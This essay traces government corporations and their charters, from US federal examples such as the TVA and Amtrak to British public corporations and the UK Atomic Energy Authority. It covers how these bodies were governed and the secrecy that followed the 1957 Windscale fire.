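# Government corporations as vehicles for state technology projects, from the TVA to the Postal Service

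## What a government corporation is and what its charter decides

A government corporation is a corporate body that a legislature creates by statute to carry out a public purpose, usually by selling goods or services or by lending money. Examples include the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which sells electricity in the American South; the United States Postal Service; and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits. The federal government first acquired such a company outright in 1903, when it bought the Panama Railroad Company, and most later ones date from wars and depressions.

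A government corporation's charter is the statute that creates it. Unlike the American states, the federal government has no general incorporation law under which anyone who meets the conditions can form a company. Congress therefore writes each charter separately, and no two corporations have quite the same powers or the same people in control.

### Definitions and neighbours

There is no agreed definition of a government corporation. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government Corporations*, a 2011 report by the research staff of Congress, defines one as a federal agency that provides a market-oriented product or service for a public purpose and is meant to earn roughly what it spends. By that definition there were 17. One title of the federal code is broader and covers any corporation that the government owns or controls. Another, *Title 31*, which now contains the Government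 Corporation Control Act of 1945, only lists ten "mixed-ownership" corporations, in which the government and private holders share ownership or control, and sixteen "wholly owned" ones. The list includes the Pennsylvania Avenue Development Corporation, which ceased to exist in 1996, and omits the Postal Service. *Government Corporations*, a 1995 report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, found 22 bodies that described themselves as government corporations and five more that people generally classed as such.

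The neighbouring forms are easier to tell apart. A department runs mainly on money that Congress appropriates, and its secretary answers to the president. An independent regulatory commission, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, makes rules for other people's businesses. Its members serve fixed terms, and Congress has commonly allowed the president to dismiss such members only for stated faults such as neglect of duty (for-cause protection), though how far the Constitution permits this is disputed. A government-sponsored enterprise (GSE), such as the mortgage company Fannie Mae, has private owners, a federal charter, a public mission and legal privileges. It borrows cheaply because investors believe the state will pay its debts, although no law requires it to (an implicit guarantee). Some private bodies merely hold a federal charter, which *Congressional or Federal Charters* (Kosar,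 2013) defines as a federal statute that establishes a corporation. The American National Red Cross has one, and the Northern Pacific Railroad had one.

Official labels do not reliably show even who owns a corporation. Congress created the Resolution Trust Corporation in 1989 to deal with the collapse of the savings and loan industry. It was officially a mixed-ownership corporation, but the trade magazine Government Executive (1995) noted that it had never had a private owner.

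People often call such bodies "independent", which can mean independent of the president or of Congress. *Bureaucracy at the boundary* (O'Connell, 2014) places agencies on an axis with presidential control at the top and congressional control at the bottom; those near the middle face little of either. But the two kinds of independence come from different clauses. For-cause protection weakens the president's control, while revenue from customers weakens that of Congress, which it regularly exercises through appropriations. A commissioner may be hard to dismiss and still have to ask Congress for money. The Government National Mortgage Association ("Ginnie Mae"), by contrast, earns revenue, but its single administrator answers to a department secretary and ultimately to the president. A single axis also has no obvious place for a body that both branches control tightly, such as the passenger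 railroad Amtrak.

### Why a legislature chooses the form

President Harry Truman's 1948 budget message set out what became the standard criteria for when to use a government corporation. He said the corporate form suits programmes that are mainly commercial, meaning they produce revenue, could at least potentially pay for themselves, and involve many business-type dealings with the public. Such programmes need more flexibility than an ordinary appropriations budget allows. GAO has since reported that its own studies, and those of the Congressional Research Service and the National Academy of Public Administration, generally support Truman's criteria.

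The case for a government corporation is strongest when investment is slow and expensive. A power station takes years to build, and a manager who must win a new appropriation each year can't promise suppliers money for the later stages. A corporation can set its revenue against the cost of the whole project. It can also hire when demand rises and cut staff when it falls. Because customers pay, the argument goes, taxpayers have less need for the detailed budget controls that bind a department.

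Some reasons for choosing a corporation are less flattering. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress finds it politically easier to exempt a corporate body than a traditional agency from general management laws, such as limits on pay and the Freedom of Information Act. An earlier Congressional Research Service report (2006) also cites a belief that flexible management requires special laws for each body, even if they make it somewhat less accountable to elected representatives. The Congressional Research Service's *The Quasi Government* sets out the position of critics of hybrid bodies, who think this trade-off erodes political accountability.

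Truman's argument holds only for corporations with paying customers. The Legal Services Corporation and the Corporation for Public Broadcasting perform no commercial function and depend on annual appropriations. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress made them corporations largely to insulate them from the central management agencies. A research body with nothing yet to sell would likewise have the exemptions without the market discipline that is supposed to justify them.

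### The clauses of a charter

A charter's purpose clause can be a single sentence or, as with Amtrak, a long list of orders. According to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015), Congress requires the railroad to provide efficient travel between cities, keep subsidies down and offer reduced fares to elderly and disabled passengers. It must also maintain a route between Louisiana and Florida, and weigh seven considerations in a fixed order when it improves its north-eastern line. A broad purpose lets managers choose among goals, while each specific requirement moves a choice to Congress. Conflicting goals, such as low subsidies and reduced fares, return some discretion to managers, who have to decide which goal takes priority.

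Ownership matters mainly because of the votes it carries. The federal government took 20 percent of the stock of the second Bank of the United States in 1816, and the president appointed five of its 25 directors. The other shareholders elected the rest and so had control. Amtrak had four private shareholders, who had not had a vote on directors since 1981, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995).

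A full sale changes what a corporation's directors owe and to whom. Under a 1992 law, the Department of Energy's uranium enrichment plants became a wholly owned government corporation, the U.S. Enrichment Corporation, and in July 1998 the government sold its stock to investors for about $1.9 billion. Less than a year later, the board cancelled a laser enrichment technology on which the department had spent over $2 billion, because it judged the technology commercially unviable. By October 1999 the company was also asking Congress for relief from an agreement to buy Russian weapons uranium at above-market prices. Energy officials were dismayed, but the directors now had a duty to shareholders, and the government had lost its power to overrule them when it sold its stock.

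The president usually nominates directors and the Senate confirms them. Restrictions on the president's choice give influence to Congress or to the groups it names. At the time of *Lebron*, one Amtrak director had to come from a list drawn up by an association of rail unions, another had to be a state governor, and a third had to represent business. By 2015 Congress had replaced these seats with rules that required appointees to have transport experience and allowed no more than five of the president's seven appointees to belong to one party.

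Omissions from a charter matter most when they concern the removal of directors. Amtrak's statute gave directors no for-cause protection, and the executive branch concluded that the president could dismiss his appointees at will, meaning without cause. On that reading, a charter that doesn't address removal lets the president dismiss the directors he appointed at will.

How the chief executive is chosen can matter as much as how the directors are chosen. A full-time board once managed TVA directly; now a part-time board selects a chief executive who reports to it. Cabinet-level officials sit on the board of the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, which keeps it close to the administration of the day. Scholars have long argued over whether a board is worth having. Marshall Dimock, writing in 1949, thought that a separate body with its own directors was inherently more likely to succeed than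 a department. Harold Seidman replied that private companies have boards to represent several owners, and a government corporation has only one. In 1981 the National Academy of Public Administration sided with Seidman and recommended an administrator with full executive powers and an advisory board, arguing that a governing board may cut or confuse the line of authority from the president. Both sides broadly agree that if a part-time board of outsiders hires and fires the chief executive, a president who wants a new one has to work through the board first. They disagree about whether that obstacle does any good.

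Borrowing powers determine how long a corporation can go without asking anyone for money. Some corporations may borrow through the Federal Financing Bank, a small corporation inside the Treasury, which gives the Treasury influence over them. If a corporation can sell bonds to the public, its managers must satisfy private lenders. A statutory debt ceiling gives Congress influence, at least when the corporation nears it. Congress tends to be less involved at other times. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can limit a corporation's use of its funds but seldom does, because members pay little attention to agencies with little direct effect on the budget.

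A corporation's audit clause determines who hears bad news first. If the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, does the audit, Congress has its own source of facts. Under the rules Congress adopted in 1990, the corporation's inspector general does the annual audit or picks an outside auditor. If there is no inspector general, the head of the corporation picks the auditor. This lets the person who may have the most to hide choose who examines the accounts, although the Comptroller General may still review them.

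The power to sue and be sued mainly benefits the corporation's suppliers and customers. A contractor in a dispute with a government department has traditionally had to go through a laborious claims procedure and, after winning, wait for an appropriation. A contractor can take a corporation to court and usually get a prompt settlement, which presumably makes contractors more willing to sign with one. A corporation that conducts its own lawsuits also gains some freedom from the attorney general, who otherwise controls the government's litigation.

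Finally, a charter determines how the corporation can be dissolved. The second Bank's charter lapsed in 1836 despite fierce efforts to renew it. A fixed term favours opponents, who need only block a renewal, whereas ending a corporation with a perpetual charter, such as TVA, requires a new law. Congress can also plan for a sale. It created the freight railroad Conrail in 1976 from seven bankrupt lines, and the government invested some $8 billion over about ten years before selling it for roughly $2 billion. On the sale price alone that was a heavy loss, though the region had a working freight network again. In Amtrak's charter, Congress expressly reserved the right to repeal or amend the statute at any time.

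### What the Amtrak cases settled

In *Reinventing the Government Corporation* (1995), Froomkin complained that the legal status of federal corporations remained unclear after 200 years. The Supreme Court clarified part of it that year in a case about Amtrak. Congress had declared in the 1970 statute creating Amtrak that the railroad would not be a government agency. In November 1992, Michael Lebron, who made billboard displays about public issues, signed a contract to show one in New York's Pennsylvania Station, but Amtrak rejected his design because it was political. Lebron sued under the First Amendment, which applies to the government, not to private companies. The trial court ruled for him, but the court of appeals reversed, relying in part on Congress's disclaimer.

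The U.S. Supreme Court agreed with Lebron, eight to one, that Amtrak is part of the government for First Amendment purposes. Under its test, a corporation has that status if the government creates it by special law to further governmental objectives and keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors. Justice Scalia reasoned for the majority that a state could otherwise escape its constitutional duties by incorporating. He gave the example of Louisiana bringing back segregated trains by creating its own Amtrak. Justice O'Connor dissented, objecting that Lebron had disavowed this argument in the lower courts. She added that the advertising policy began with the private Pennsylvania Railroad and that no presidential appointee had directed the refusal. Her point about who made the decision is fair, but the majority's test depends on who controls the board.

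The disclaimer still has some effect. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's syllabus to *Lebron* (1995), the official summary of the ruling, Congress can use it to exempt a corporation from administrative statutes and to strip it of the government's immunity from suit, but not to decide whether citizens have constitutional rights against the corporation.

Twenty years later the question returned in a case that mattered more for how charters are designed. A 2008 law had required Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration to write joint standards for train performance, including delays that the freight railroads cause on their own tracks. The freight companies sued, arguing that Congress can't give regulatory power to a private company, and the court of appeals agreed. The U.S. Supreme Court vacated that ruling, relying on the government's actual control of Amtrak rather than its label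 in the statute: the secretary of transportation held all the preferred stock and most of the common stock, the president appointed most of the board and could apparently dismiss his appointees at will, and Amtrak had received more than $41 billion in subsidies over 43 years. Congress had removed Amtrak from the Title 31 list in 1997, but this didn't change the result.

Justice Alito joined the opinion but added that if Amtrak is part of the government, the people who run it must meet the constitutional rules for public officers, and he doubted that they did. The Constitution requires the president of the United States to appoint principal officers with the Senate's consent, but Amtrak's president, who sat on the board and could perhaps break a tie, was chosen by the other directors. The Court left such questions to the lower court. The problem extends beyond Amtrak, because letting a board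 choose its own chief executive is among the most common ways to limit politicians' influence. Protecting directors from removal without cause would not take a corporation outside the government either. In *Lebron* the Court likened Amtrak to the regulatory commissions, whose members had that protection, and called the difference in removal rules minor for its purposes. A surer way to take a corporation outside the government is to give up the power to appoint most of its board, as Congress did with the satellite company Comsat in 1962.

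### Four views of the form

There are four views on how to write these clauses. Advocates of autonomy, who look to the TVA of 1933, want a board that can run a business for years without taking orders from politicians. Those who care most about speed prefer the wartime corporation, which can buy, build and hire faster than a department while staying under close executive direction. Supporters of the 1945 Act drew the opposite lesson from those corporations and wanted budgets and audits that would bring them back under central control. The fourth group favours shared ownership on the pattern of Comsat, with private capital and private votes on the board. The four groups disagree about whether a charter can protect directors from a president who wants to remove them, and whether the size of a board and the length of its members' terms add any protection. They also disagree about who should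 check a corporation that covers its own costs, and who bears the loss if one with private owners fails.

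## The case for autonomy: the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933

In *Call for Legislation to Create the Tennessee Valley Authority*, President Franklin Roosevelt (1933) summed up the case for autonomy by asking Congress for a corporation with government powers and "the flexibility and initiative of a private enterprise". The corporation could take land as a state does, and its managers could hire, buy and sell as a business does. According to TVA's own history, when Senator George Norris of Nebraska asked how he would explain such a body, Roosevelt laughed and called it "neither fish nor fowl". Roosevelt also wanted it to have "the broadest duty of planning" for the whole Tennessee River basin, from flood control and soil erosion to the siting of industry. He didn't mention in his message who should be able to overrule the managers.

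### The quarrel over Muscle Shoals

The TVA inherited a property that politicians had argued about for more than a decade. During the First World War, the federal government began building Wilson Dam at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, along with two plants to make nitrates for explosives. The war ended before the plants were of any use. But nitrates could also be used in fertilizer, and the dam could produce far more electricity than the government needed, so the government had to decide who would run the dam and plants and who would sell the power.

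Norris, a progressive Republican, wanted the government to do both. Spartacus Educational's *Tennessee Valley Authority* recounts that he twice got a bill through Congress, but Calvin Coolidge and then Herbert Hoover vetoed it as socialist planning. The private utilities, which had left most farms in the valley without electricity, opposed it just as strongly. Teaching American History's *Happy 90th Birthday Tennessee Valley Authority* puts average annual income in the region at $639, compared with about $1,500 nationally.

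Wendell Willkie, president of Commonwealth and Southern, led the resistance. His holding company controlled nearly all the operating utilities in the valley. *Crisis Behind The TVA*, a history in the magazine *Invention & Technology*, describes his testimony against the 1933 bill: he wanted TVA to sell its electricity to the utilities, which would resell it at a profit, and he warned that direct sales to consumers would make some $400 million of his company's securities worthless. Congress passed the bill anyway, and Roosevelt signed it on 18 May 1933.

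### The charter clause by clause

The *Tennessee Valley Authority Act of 1933* put three directors in charge of the TVA. The president appointed them with the Senate's consent and named the chairman, and the board chose all other staff. Directors had to work full time, for $10,000 a year and the use of a government house near Muscle Shoals. They could hold no financial interest in power or fertilizer companies. They also had to "profess a belief in the feasibility and wisdom of this Act", which kept out anyone who might take the job to shut the TVA down.

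The three directors served staggered terms. The first three terms ran for three, six and nine years, and every later one for nine, so a seat came up every third year. A president could ordinarily expect to fill one or two seats in a single four-year term, and two directors were both a majority and the quorum the board needed to act. The long terms therefore delayed a president's control of the board without ensuring that the board would outlast him.

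The hiring clauses gave the board more freedom than almost any department had. It could appoint staff without regard to the civil-service laws, set their pay (up to a director's salary) and dismiss them at its discretion. But those laws had also kept party workers out of government jobs, and a construction programme in a poor region had many jobs to fill. Section 6 therefore banned any "political test or qualification" in appointments and promotions, and required that they be based on merit and efficiency.

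The charter provided two ways to remove a director. Congress could remove one "at any time by a concurrent resolution", which required a vote of both houses but no presidential signature or stated reason. A director whom the president found guilty of breaking the ban on political tests "shall be removed from office by the President". The charter did not specify whether the president could dismiss a director for any other reason, a question that became urgent when Roosevelt removed the chairman, Arthur Morgan, in 1938.

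The board had nearly complete discretion over power sales. It could sign contracts for up to twenty years, or up to thirty with a public body that built its own transmission line. It had to give preference to states, counties, towns and non-profit cooperatives as customers, and to put households and farms ahead of industry. Contracts with companies that resold power for profit had to let TVA cancel on five years' notice if public bodies needed the electricity. TVA could also cap those companies' resale prices. No outside regulator had to approve TVA's own prices.

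The board had less freedom over money. It could issue up to $50 million in bonds, with the Treasury secretary approving the amounts and prices, and needed appropriations for anything larger. Only with a 1959 law did the TVA become self-financing, paying for operations and investment from sales and borrowing. Congress also required an annual report listing the name and salary of everyone paid more than $1,500, and an audit by the Comptroller General at least once a year. The War Department could requisition explosives at cost and power for the river's locks at no charge.

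Roosevelt's message had asked for a corporation with a duty to plan for the region, but the Act's planning sections instead authorised the president to make surveys and general plans, within whatever money Congress provided, and to recommend further laws. TVA's own enumerated powers concerned dams, fertilizer and electricity. Roosevelt's *Message to Congress on the Tennessee Valley Authority* (1940) still put the wider purpose first, calling it an "utter fallacy" that the Act was mainly about power. *The POWER of the Tennessee Valley Authority in the 1930s* (Martorelli, 2022) likewise finds that the 1933 law implicitly treated electricity as a by-product of navigation and flood control. But electricity was the product with paying customers, and a corporation that wants independence has a strong reason to favour whatever earns it money.

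### Lilienthal's argument

David Lilienthal, one of the TVA's first directors, made the best-known case for its autonomy. He was a former labour lawyer who had chaired Wisconsin's utility commission. In *TVA: Democracy on the March* (1944), he argued that Washington's departments divide a region by subject, with one bureau handling navigation, another soil and a third power, so nobody is responsible for the river as a whole. He thought a regional corporation could manage the river as a single system and make decisions locally. Congress, in his view, should set the aims and judge the results but leave the methods to the managers.

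Lilienthal's second claim, about politicians, was that "a river has no politics" and that an engineer's party has no bearing on whether he can design a dam. The early hiring record gives him some support. Senator Kenneth McKellar of Tennessee expected federal jobs to go to his supporters, and he tried from the start to make TVA hire that way. TIME's *TVA's Triumph* reports that he failed and that TVA kept awarding jobs on merit. Lilienthal's argument is weaker for decisions such as whose farms a reservoir will cover or whether a city or a private company gets cheap power, which are political no matter who makes them.

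He also thought that local people should do as much of the work as possible, and called this "grass-roots democracy". Invention & Technology traces the idea to his deep distrust of social planning from above, which he tended to equate with totalitarianism. He liked the clause favouring municipal and cooperative customers for the same reason, as it put electricity distribution under local control.

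Arthur Morgan, an engineer and college president, believed nearly the opposite. He wanted TVA to remake the valley, and favoured a law to take land from farmers who refused to control erosion. He also wanted peace with the utilities. Lilienthal firmly rejected Willkie's proposal that TVA sell its power only at the dam. Morgan thought it a reasonable compromise, according to the encyclopedia entry *Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA)*, because it would leave TVA free to get on with its other programmes.

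The charter offered no way to settle this. Roosevelt and Morgan seem to have expected the chairman to act as chief executive, but the Act gave the three directors equal authority. In August 1933 Lilienthal and the third director, the agriculturalist Harcourt Morgan (no relation), outvoted the chairman and took full control of their own parts of the programme. The dispute over the utilities went to the White House within months. Roosevelt sided with the chairman at first, and early in 1934 Lilienthal reluctantly negotiated a truce with Willkie, under which TVA bought some local companies and agreed for a time not to take customers from the rest. Despite the board's formal autonomy, disagreement among its directors had led it to ask the president to decide its most important commercial question in its first year.

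The truce failed. Barely six months after the deal, stockholders of the Alabama Power Company sued to stop it, arguing that TVA had no constitutional right to sell electricity. TVA lost in the trial court, but in February 1936 the Supreme Court upheld the deal eight to one, leaving open the wider question of public distribution. More lawsuits followed, and the utilities ran new lines into areas TVA was about to serve. The fight largely ended in 1939, when Commonwealth and Southern sold its Tennessee electric business to TVA and local public bodies for about $78 million.

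### What TVA built

The TVA Act had authorised the War or Interior Department to build the first new dam, at Cove Creek on the Clinch River, but Roosevelt gave the job to TVA. Work on what became Norris Dam began in October 1933 and finished in March 1936. By the end of 1944 TVA had built sixteen dams. Wilson Dam had about 184,000 kilowatts of generating capacity when TVA took it over. By the end of the war the whole system had more than two million, including steam plants and stations bought from the utilities.

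TVA built its wartime projects fastest. *The First Prophet of Abundance*, an essay on Lilienthal in the magazine Asterisk, reports that TVA built the huge Douglas Dam in little more than a year, with few accidents, and that the dam powered war factories and the secret uranium works at Oak Ridge. Lilienthal had become chairman in 1941, and the early bickering was mostly forgotten.

Some of this speed came from the charter. TVA hired outside the civil service, so it could build its dams largely with its own workforce instead of contractors, and it moved experienced crews and equipment from one site to the next. But the money came mainly from Congress, the Depression made labour plentiful, and the war gave TVA high priority for materials. TVA's independence helped it build dams quickly once Congress had funded them, but did little to secure the funding. McKellar opposed Douglas Dam in 1941,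 for example, and Congress funded it only after Pearl Harbor.

TVA's prices were low from the beginning. Tupelo, Mississippi, became its first city customer in February 1934. Households there paid three cents a kilowatt-hour for the first 50 each month, and the rate fell in steps to under half a cent for the heaviest use. The national average was then about five and a half cents. Private utilities called the comparison unfair, with some justification. The charter let TVA's own board decide, with the president's approval, how much of a dam's cost to charge to electricity and how much to flood control, navigation or defence. Charging more to the other purposes made its power look cheaper. TVA also paid Alabama and Tennessee a share of its gross power sales from dams in each state, at first 5 percent, instead of ordinary taxes. Still, cheap power led people to use more of it, which spread the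 fixed costs of the dams over more sales, and private companies in the region cut their own rates.

### Selznick's criticism and the reply

The sociologist Philip Selznick accepted much of the construction record but attacked the grass-roots claim. For *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), he studied the agricultural programme, which Harcourt Morgan ran through the extension services of the region's state agricultural colleges. These services had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby dominated by better-off farmers. Selznick concluded that TVA had won the support of these groups by letting them shape its policy. He called this co-optation, in which an organisation absorbs outsiders into its decision-making to head off a threat to its survival.

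In return for this support, TVA changed its policies. Its agricultural staff came to represent the colleges' interests within the agency. TVA backed away from an early plan to keep a wide strip of public land around its reservoirs, and it sided with the colleges against other New Deal agencies, including the Farm Security Administration, which helped poor and tenant farmers. In Selznick's reading, the "grass roots" doctrine made these concessions look like democracy. Invention & Technology similarly reports that Harcourt Morgan avoided helping tenants and Black farmers where it might provoke large landowners and white racists.

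Defenders of TVA reply that it was meant to work through existing institutions, and that the alternative was direction from Washington. A contemporary review of Lilienthal's book in VQR, a literary quarterly, supports TVA with examples of cities that had to work for their own river terminals, and of a town whose new power board did so well that citizens wanted it to take over the rest of the local government. It also cites resistance across the valley to McKellar's attempts to increase congressional control of TVA's staff and finances. This evidence also fits Selznick's account, in which TVA gained such loyalty in exchange for its concessions. Selznick himself recognised that TVA's farm allies helped to protect the power programme.

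The power programme also supports the case for autonomy better than the agricultural programme does. TVA dealt with local bodies through contracts, which it could cancel if a town gave some customers better rates than others of the same class. The contracts gave local partners a business to run but no control over TVA's policy. In agriculture, TVA had no such power over the colleges, and it needed their allies in Congress every time it asked for money. Selznick's study therefore weakens the claim that autonomy frees managers from politics, at least for a corporation that still depends on appropriations. It is weaker evidence against the claim that such a corporation can build dams and sell electricity well.

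Local support also did not last once TVA needed it less. *TVA It Ain't What It Used to Be*, written decades later in American Heritage, describes the valley's farmers, ratepayers and landowners revolting against TVA just as reformers elsewhere had begun to recommend it as a model for private utilities.

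## The British case for autonomy: public corporations and atomic energy

On 18 May 1933, the day Roosevelt signed the TVA Act, a British committee chose the first members of the London Passenger Transport Board, which was to take over the capital's underground railways, buses and trams. Hansard (1933), the British Parliament's official record of debates, lists Lord Ashfield as chairman and Frank Pick as a full-time member, each for seven years. Both men had run the largest of the private transport groups, so the top managers stayed on after the change of ownership.

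The British call such a body a public corporation. The chief advocate of this model was Herbert Morrison, the Labour politician who had drafted the London bill as minister of transport. Like Lilienthal at TVA, he wanted managers to run a public business without constant interference from politicians. He also described in some detail what politicians should do instead.

### Morrison's model

Morrison's reasons came from his own time in office. In *Socialisation and Transport* (1933) he argued that a minister could not really manage a large industry, and that one who tried would have no time left to nationalise the next. He also worried that election candidates would promise lower fares and higher wages to voters with a personal interest in them. Members of Parliament would then pass the pressure on to the minister, along with letters from people who wanted jobs.

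He therefore wanted the minister to choose board members for their ability. He refused seats to the former shareholders, who would have made the board too much like that of a private company. He also doubted that a board of full-time technical experts would work, because each would defend his own department and hesitate to criticise a colleague's. Members would serve fixed terms, and the minister would consult the Treasury on appointments and could dismiss a member for inability or misbehaviour.

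The minister would have a few duties listed in the statute, but otherwise "no right to interfere with the work of the Board". A tribunal would hear appeals about fares, and the Treasury might have to approve new borrowing. Parliament could still ask questions and hold debates. The minister would pass on the board's answers, but he could tell the board that he would not defend an answer he thought poor.

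Morrison expected much of the real contact between chairman and minister to be informal. Before a delicate decision, he wrote, the chairman would probably have "an unofficial talk with the minister" to learn his views, not to take instructions. He was confident that no self-respecting board would tolerate political interference. But the same minister would decide whether to reappoint the chairman, and because the talk was private, nobody else would know how firmly he had expressed his views.

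The coalition government that inherited the bill took appointments away from the minister. Under the *London Passenger Transport Act 1933*, five "Appointing Trustees" chose the first board. They included the chairman of the London County Council and the heads of the bankers', solicitors' and accountants' associations. A board member joined them to fill later vacancies. According to Hansard's record of the debate on clause 1, the government wanted to keep political changes from affecting the board's membership. Morrison wanted "somebody definite to shoot at" and thought the arrangement ridiculous, since each trustee could blame the others for a bad choice.

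He had a point about accountability, but the Act did protect the board. Members served for three to seven years, and the minister had to consult the trustees before removing them for inability or misbehaviour. The board also had to set fares that covered its costs, so it did not need a yearly grant from Parliament.

### General directions and private pressure

The Labour government elected in 1945 nationalised coal, the railways, electricity and gas, among other industries. Its statutes kept Morrison's boards but gave ministers more power than he had proposed in 1933. The Coal Industry Nationalisation Act of 1946 let the minister, after consulting the National Coal Board, give it "directions of a general character" on matters he thought affected the national interest. The board had to obey them. Its large investment programmes also had to follow lines he had approved.

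Protection from removal became weaker under the *Transport Act 1947*. Members of the new transport commission held office on the terms of their appointment, and the statute no longer limited dismissal to inability or misbehaviour.

The word "general" was meant to divide policy from management. A minister could in principle tell the Coal Board what national need it had to meet, but not which pit to close. Hansard records that Prime Minister Clement Attlee made the same distinction in Parliament in 1948, saying that boards managed the industries and ministers answered only for their own statutory responsibilities. Those responsibilities were broad and included board members' salaries and research programmes, as Morrison told the Commons in 1950.

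Ministers hardly ever used the formal power. Fred Lee, minister of power in the mid-1960s, said that he had found no occasion to issue a general direction. In the same exchange, recorded in Hansard, the Conservative MP Sir Richard Nugent complained that Lee and a colleague had been interfering with gas prices. Both claims could be true, because ministers could make private requests instead. These need not leave any record, whereas the Coal Act required the board to mention any direction in its annual report. *Political control of state owned utilities in the UK* (2019), by the consultancy Oxera, finds that ministers preferred informal influence because it let them intervene often and avoid parliamentary scrutiny. It cites the economists John Vickers and George Yarrow, who concluded in 1988 that ministers rarely gave general guidance but commonly intervened in specific decisions, the reverse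 of what Parliament had intended.

Some chairmen resisted ministerial control. In March 1968 an MP told the Commons that the chairman of the Coal Board claimed to answer to the nation as a whole, not to individual ministers who came and went (Hansard, 1968). A well-known chairman could perhaps say this safely, but the minister still controlled the board's investment and the chairman's reappointment.

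The Commons Select Committee on Nationalised Industries investigated the problem that year. It interviewed ministers, civil servants, board chairmen and outside experts, and found much the same reversal that Vickers and Yarrow later described. It recommended that ministers state their policies openly, largely as economic rules for prices and investment, and leave boards to apply them. It also recommended a single ministry to oversee the industries' efficiency. Prime Minister Harold Wilson had dismissed the idea of a separate minister in 1965, partly on the ground that the committee had never recommended one (Hansard 1965). His government rejected the idea again after the committee recommended it.

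The committee's remedy depended on ministers wanting to be clear, but they had good reasons to be vague. A precise policy would embarrass a minister who changed his mind, or constrain his successor. Some political aims also cannot be turned into rules about prices, and a government that wants to keep a pit open until after an election is unlikely to publish that aim.

The National Economic Development Office (NEDO), which served a forum of government, employers and unions, studied the industries again in 1976. It found confusion and a lack of trust between the people who ran them and the government, according to the trade magazine Commercial Motor. It also found that there was no framework for agreeing on long-term aims and that the methods for judging managers' performance did not work. One MP took the study to mean that the arm's-length relationship had failed.

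NEDO proposed a "policy council" for each industry, with civil servants and trade unionists among its members. Commercial Motor's *State transport needs re-think* explains that the council would set objectives and the board would manage within them. Ministers could override the council in extreme circumstances, but only by issuing specific directions and publishing them at once. This would have replaced private pressure from ministers with public orders. The government rejected the councils, and in 1980 its Conservative successor decided against a general power to give specific directions. John Biffen, the minister who announced the decision, said the government wanted to keep interference in detail to a minimum (Hansard, 1980). But earlier ministers had interfered without a formal power to do so.

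### Atomic energy leaves the ministry

The atomic programme had developed inside an ordinary department, the Ministry of Supply, which also bought weapons for the armed forces. In April 1953 the government asked a committee under Lord Waverley to consider moving it out of the ministry. A BBC account reprinted in the Macau Daily Times says that the committee's report stayed secret, but that a White Paper (a government policy statement) based on it appeared that November. According to the White Paper, atomic energy had growing commercial uses, and an organisation run like a large industrial concern would suit it better than a department. Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, had long argued that civil-service rules were slowing the work.

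The United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority took over in 1954 with nearly 20,000 staff. Sir Edwin Plowden was its first chairman, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UKAEA's first 50 years*. Its board included the heads of the industrial group (Sir Christopher Hinton), research (Sir John Cockcroft) and weapons (Sir William Penney). Morrison had advised against this kind of board, on which full-time experts sat as heads of departments.

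Ministers kept far more power over atomic energy than they had over coal. The Atomic Energy Authority Act (UK Parliament, 1954) let the Lord President of the Council, a senior minister without a large department of his own, appoint every member of the Authority and set their terms. He could also give the Authority "general or particular" directions, but he had to consult it first, and he was not to regard detailed intervention as his duty unless, in his own judgment, overriding national interests required it.

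The Authority had little financial independence either. Parliament funded it through the Lord President, who could decide, with Treasury approval, what happened to anything it earned. The government's chief auditor examined its accounts. The Authority mainly gained freedom in management. Its staff were no longer civil servants, and it could organise its laboratories and factories as it chose. TVA had much the same combination of freedom in hiring and public funding while it was building its early dams.

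The Authority handled both weapons and civil work. It could develop or produce weapons only under arrangements with the minister of supply, although it could do experimental work on better nuclear explosives without such arrangements. The Lord President had to make sure that each use of atomic energy received its proper weight. Weapons and civil work also shared a technology. As *Why British nuclear flopped* explains, Britain built two reactors at Windscale, on the Cumberland coast, to make plutonium for its bomb. Their graphite cores inspired the first civilian design, the Magnox reactor, which could produce electricity or weapons-grade plutonium depending on how soon operators removed the fuel.

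Because the Authority also worked on nuclear weapons, secrecy extended to its civil work. The Lord President could cut sensitive parts from its annual report, and its sites could become prohibited places under the Official Secrets Act. Inspectors needed the Authority's consent to enter them, except for police, customs officers and specially authorised officials. Two other ministers had to approve any discharge of radioactive waste, but the Atomic Energy Authority Act left the Authority itself to ensure that radiation from its sites hurt nobody.

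### The Windscale fire

On 10 October 1957 the graphite core of Pile No. 1, one of the Windscale reactors, caught fire. Neutron bombardment gradually built up energy in the graphite, and operators had to heat the core from time to time to release it safely. This time the heating got out of control. The next morning the staff turned water on the fire, unsure what it would do, and put it out. By then radioactive iodine had escaped, and the authorities banned the sale of local milk.

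The Authority investigated the accident itself. On 15 October Plowden announced a committee of inquiry chaired by Penney, who was a member of the board responsible for the reactor, though he had not run it, and whose weapons group used the plutonium. The committee sat for nine days, interviewed 37 people and examined 73 technical exhibits. Its *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile* reached Plowden on 26 October, about two weeks after the fire.

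Prime Minister Harold Macmillan did not publish Penney's report. On 8 November he told Parliament that Penney had made the report to the Authority, to help it meet its responsibility for managing Windscale (Hansard, 1957). Parliament instead received a White Paper with a less technical account, which Penney's committee had written for the purpose. The White Paper was still critical, and the BBC's *Inquiry publishes cause of nuclear fire* lists human error, poor management and faulty instruments among the causes. But the full report and the 234 pages of evidence stayed secret for over thirty years, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Windscale Incident*.

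Historians commonly attribute Macmillan's secrecy to his efforts at the time to restore nuclear cooperation with the United States. The corporate form gave him a more respectable reason, because he could describe the report as the internal paper of a separate body. The Authority's independence therefore made it easier for a minister to withhold information from Parliament in 1957.

Macmillan also appointed Sir Alexander Fleck, the chairman of the chemical company ICI, to lead three further committees, on the Authority's organisation, on health and safety, and on the technical lessons. The government published the last technical report in July 1958. It advised that the second Windscale reactor could run again after modifications, but the Authority never restarted it.

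The larger change was the *Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act 1959*, which required private companies and the electricity boards to hold a licence to operate a reactor. A new government inspectorate enforced the licence conditions. Parliament exempted the Authority, even though the fire had been in one of its reactors, and the sites it still held came under the licensing system only in 1990. Until then, the Authority had its own safety staff, who reported to the same board as the people they checked.

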